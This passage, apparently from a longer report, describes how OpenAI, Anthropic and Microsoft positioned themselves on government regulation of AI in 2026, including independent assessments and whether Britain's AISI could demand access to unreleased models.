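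By 2026 some of the companies were asking for regulation themselves. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules for the largest developers, including independent assessments and conditions for slowing or stopping development, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. The article pointed out that rich companies can absorb the cost of compulsory tests more easily than small ones, so OpenAI's position may also suit its business. OpenAI may still be sincere, and limiting the rules to the largest developers would reduce the harm to smaller competitors.

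Jack Clark of Anthropic told the BBC that his company wanted more government involvement in overseeing AI development and wanted to be able to slow down, according to Mandiner's Hungarian-language report *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Two years earlier, he had called testing before deployment a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic asked the British Parliament to regulate them, according to Infobae.

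Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was more cautious. He told the BBC that Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines, The Indian Express reported. Guidelines would not give AISI a right of access to models. OpenAI's request for independent assessments comes closer to supporting such a right, but an American body or a private company could carry out those assessments. No developer is known to have endorsed giving Britain the power to demand access to unreleased models.
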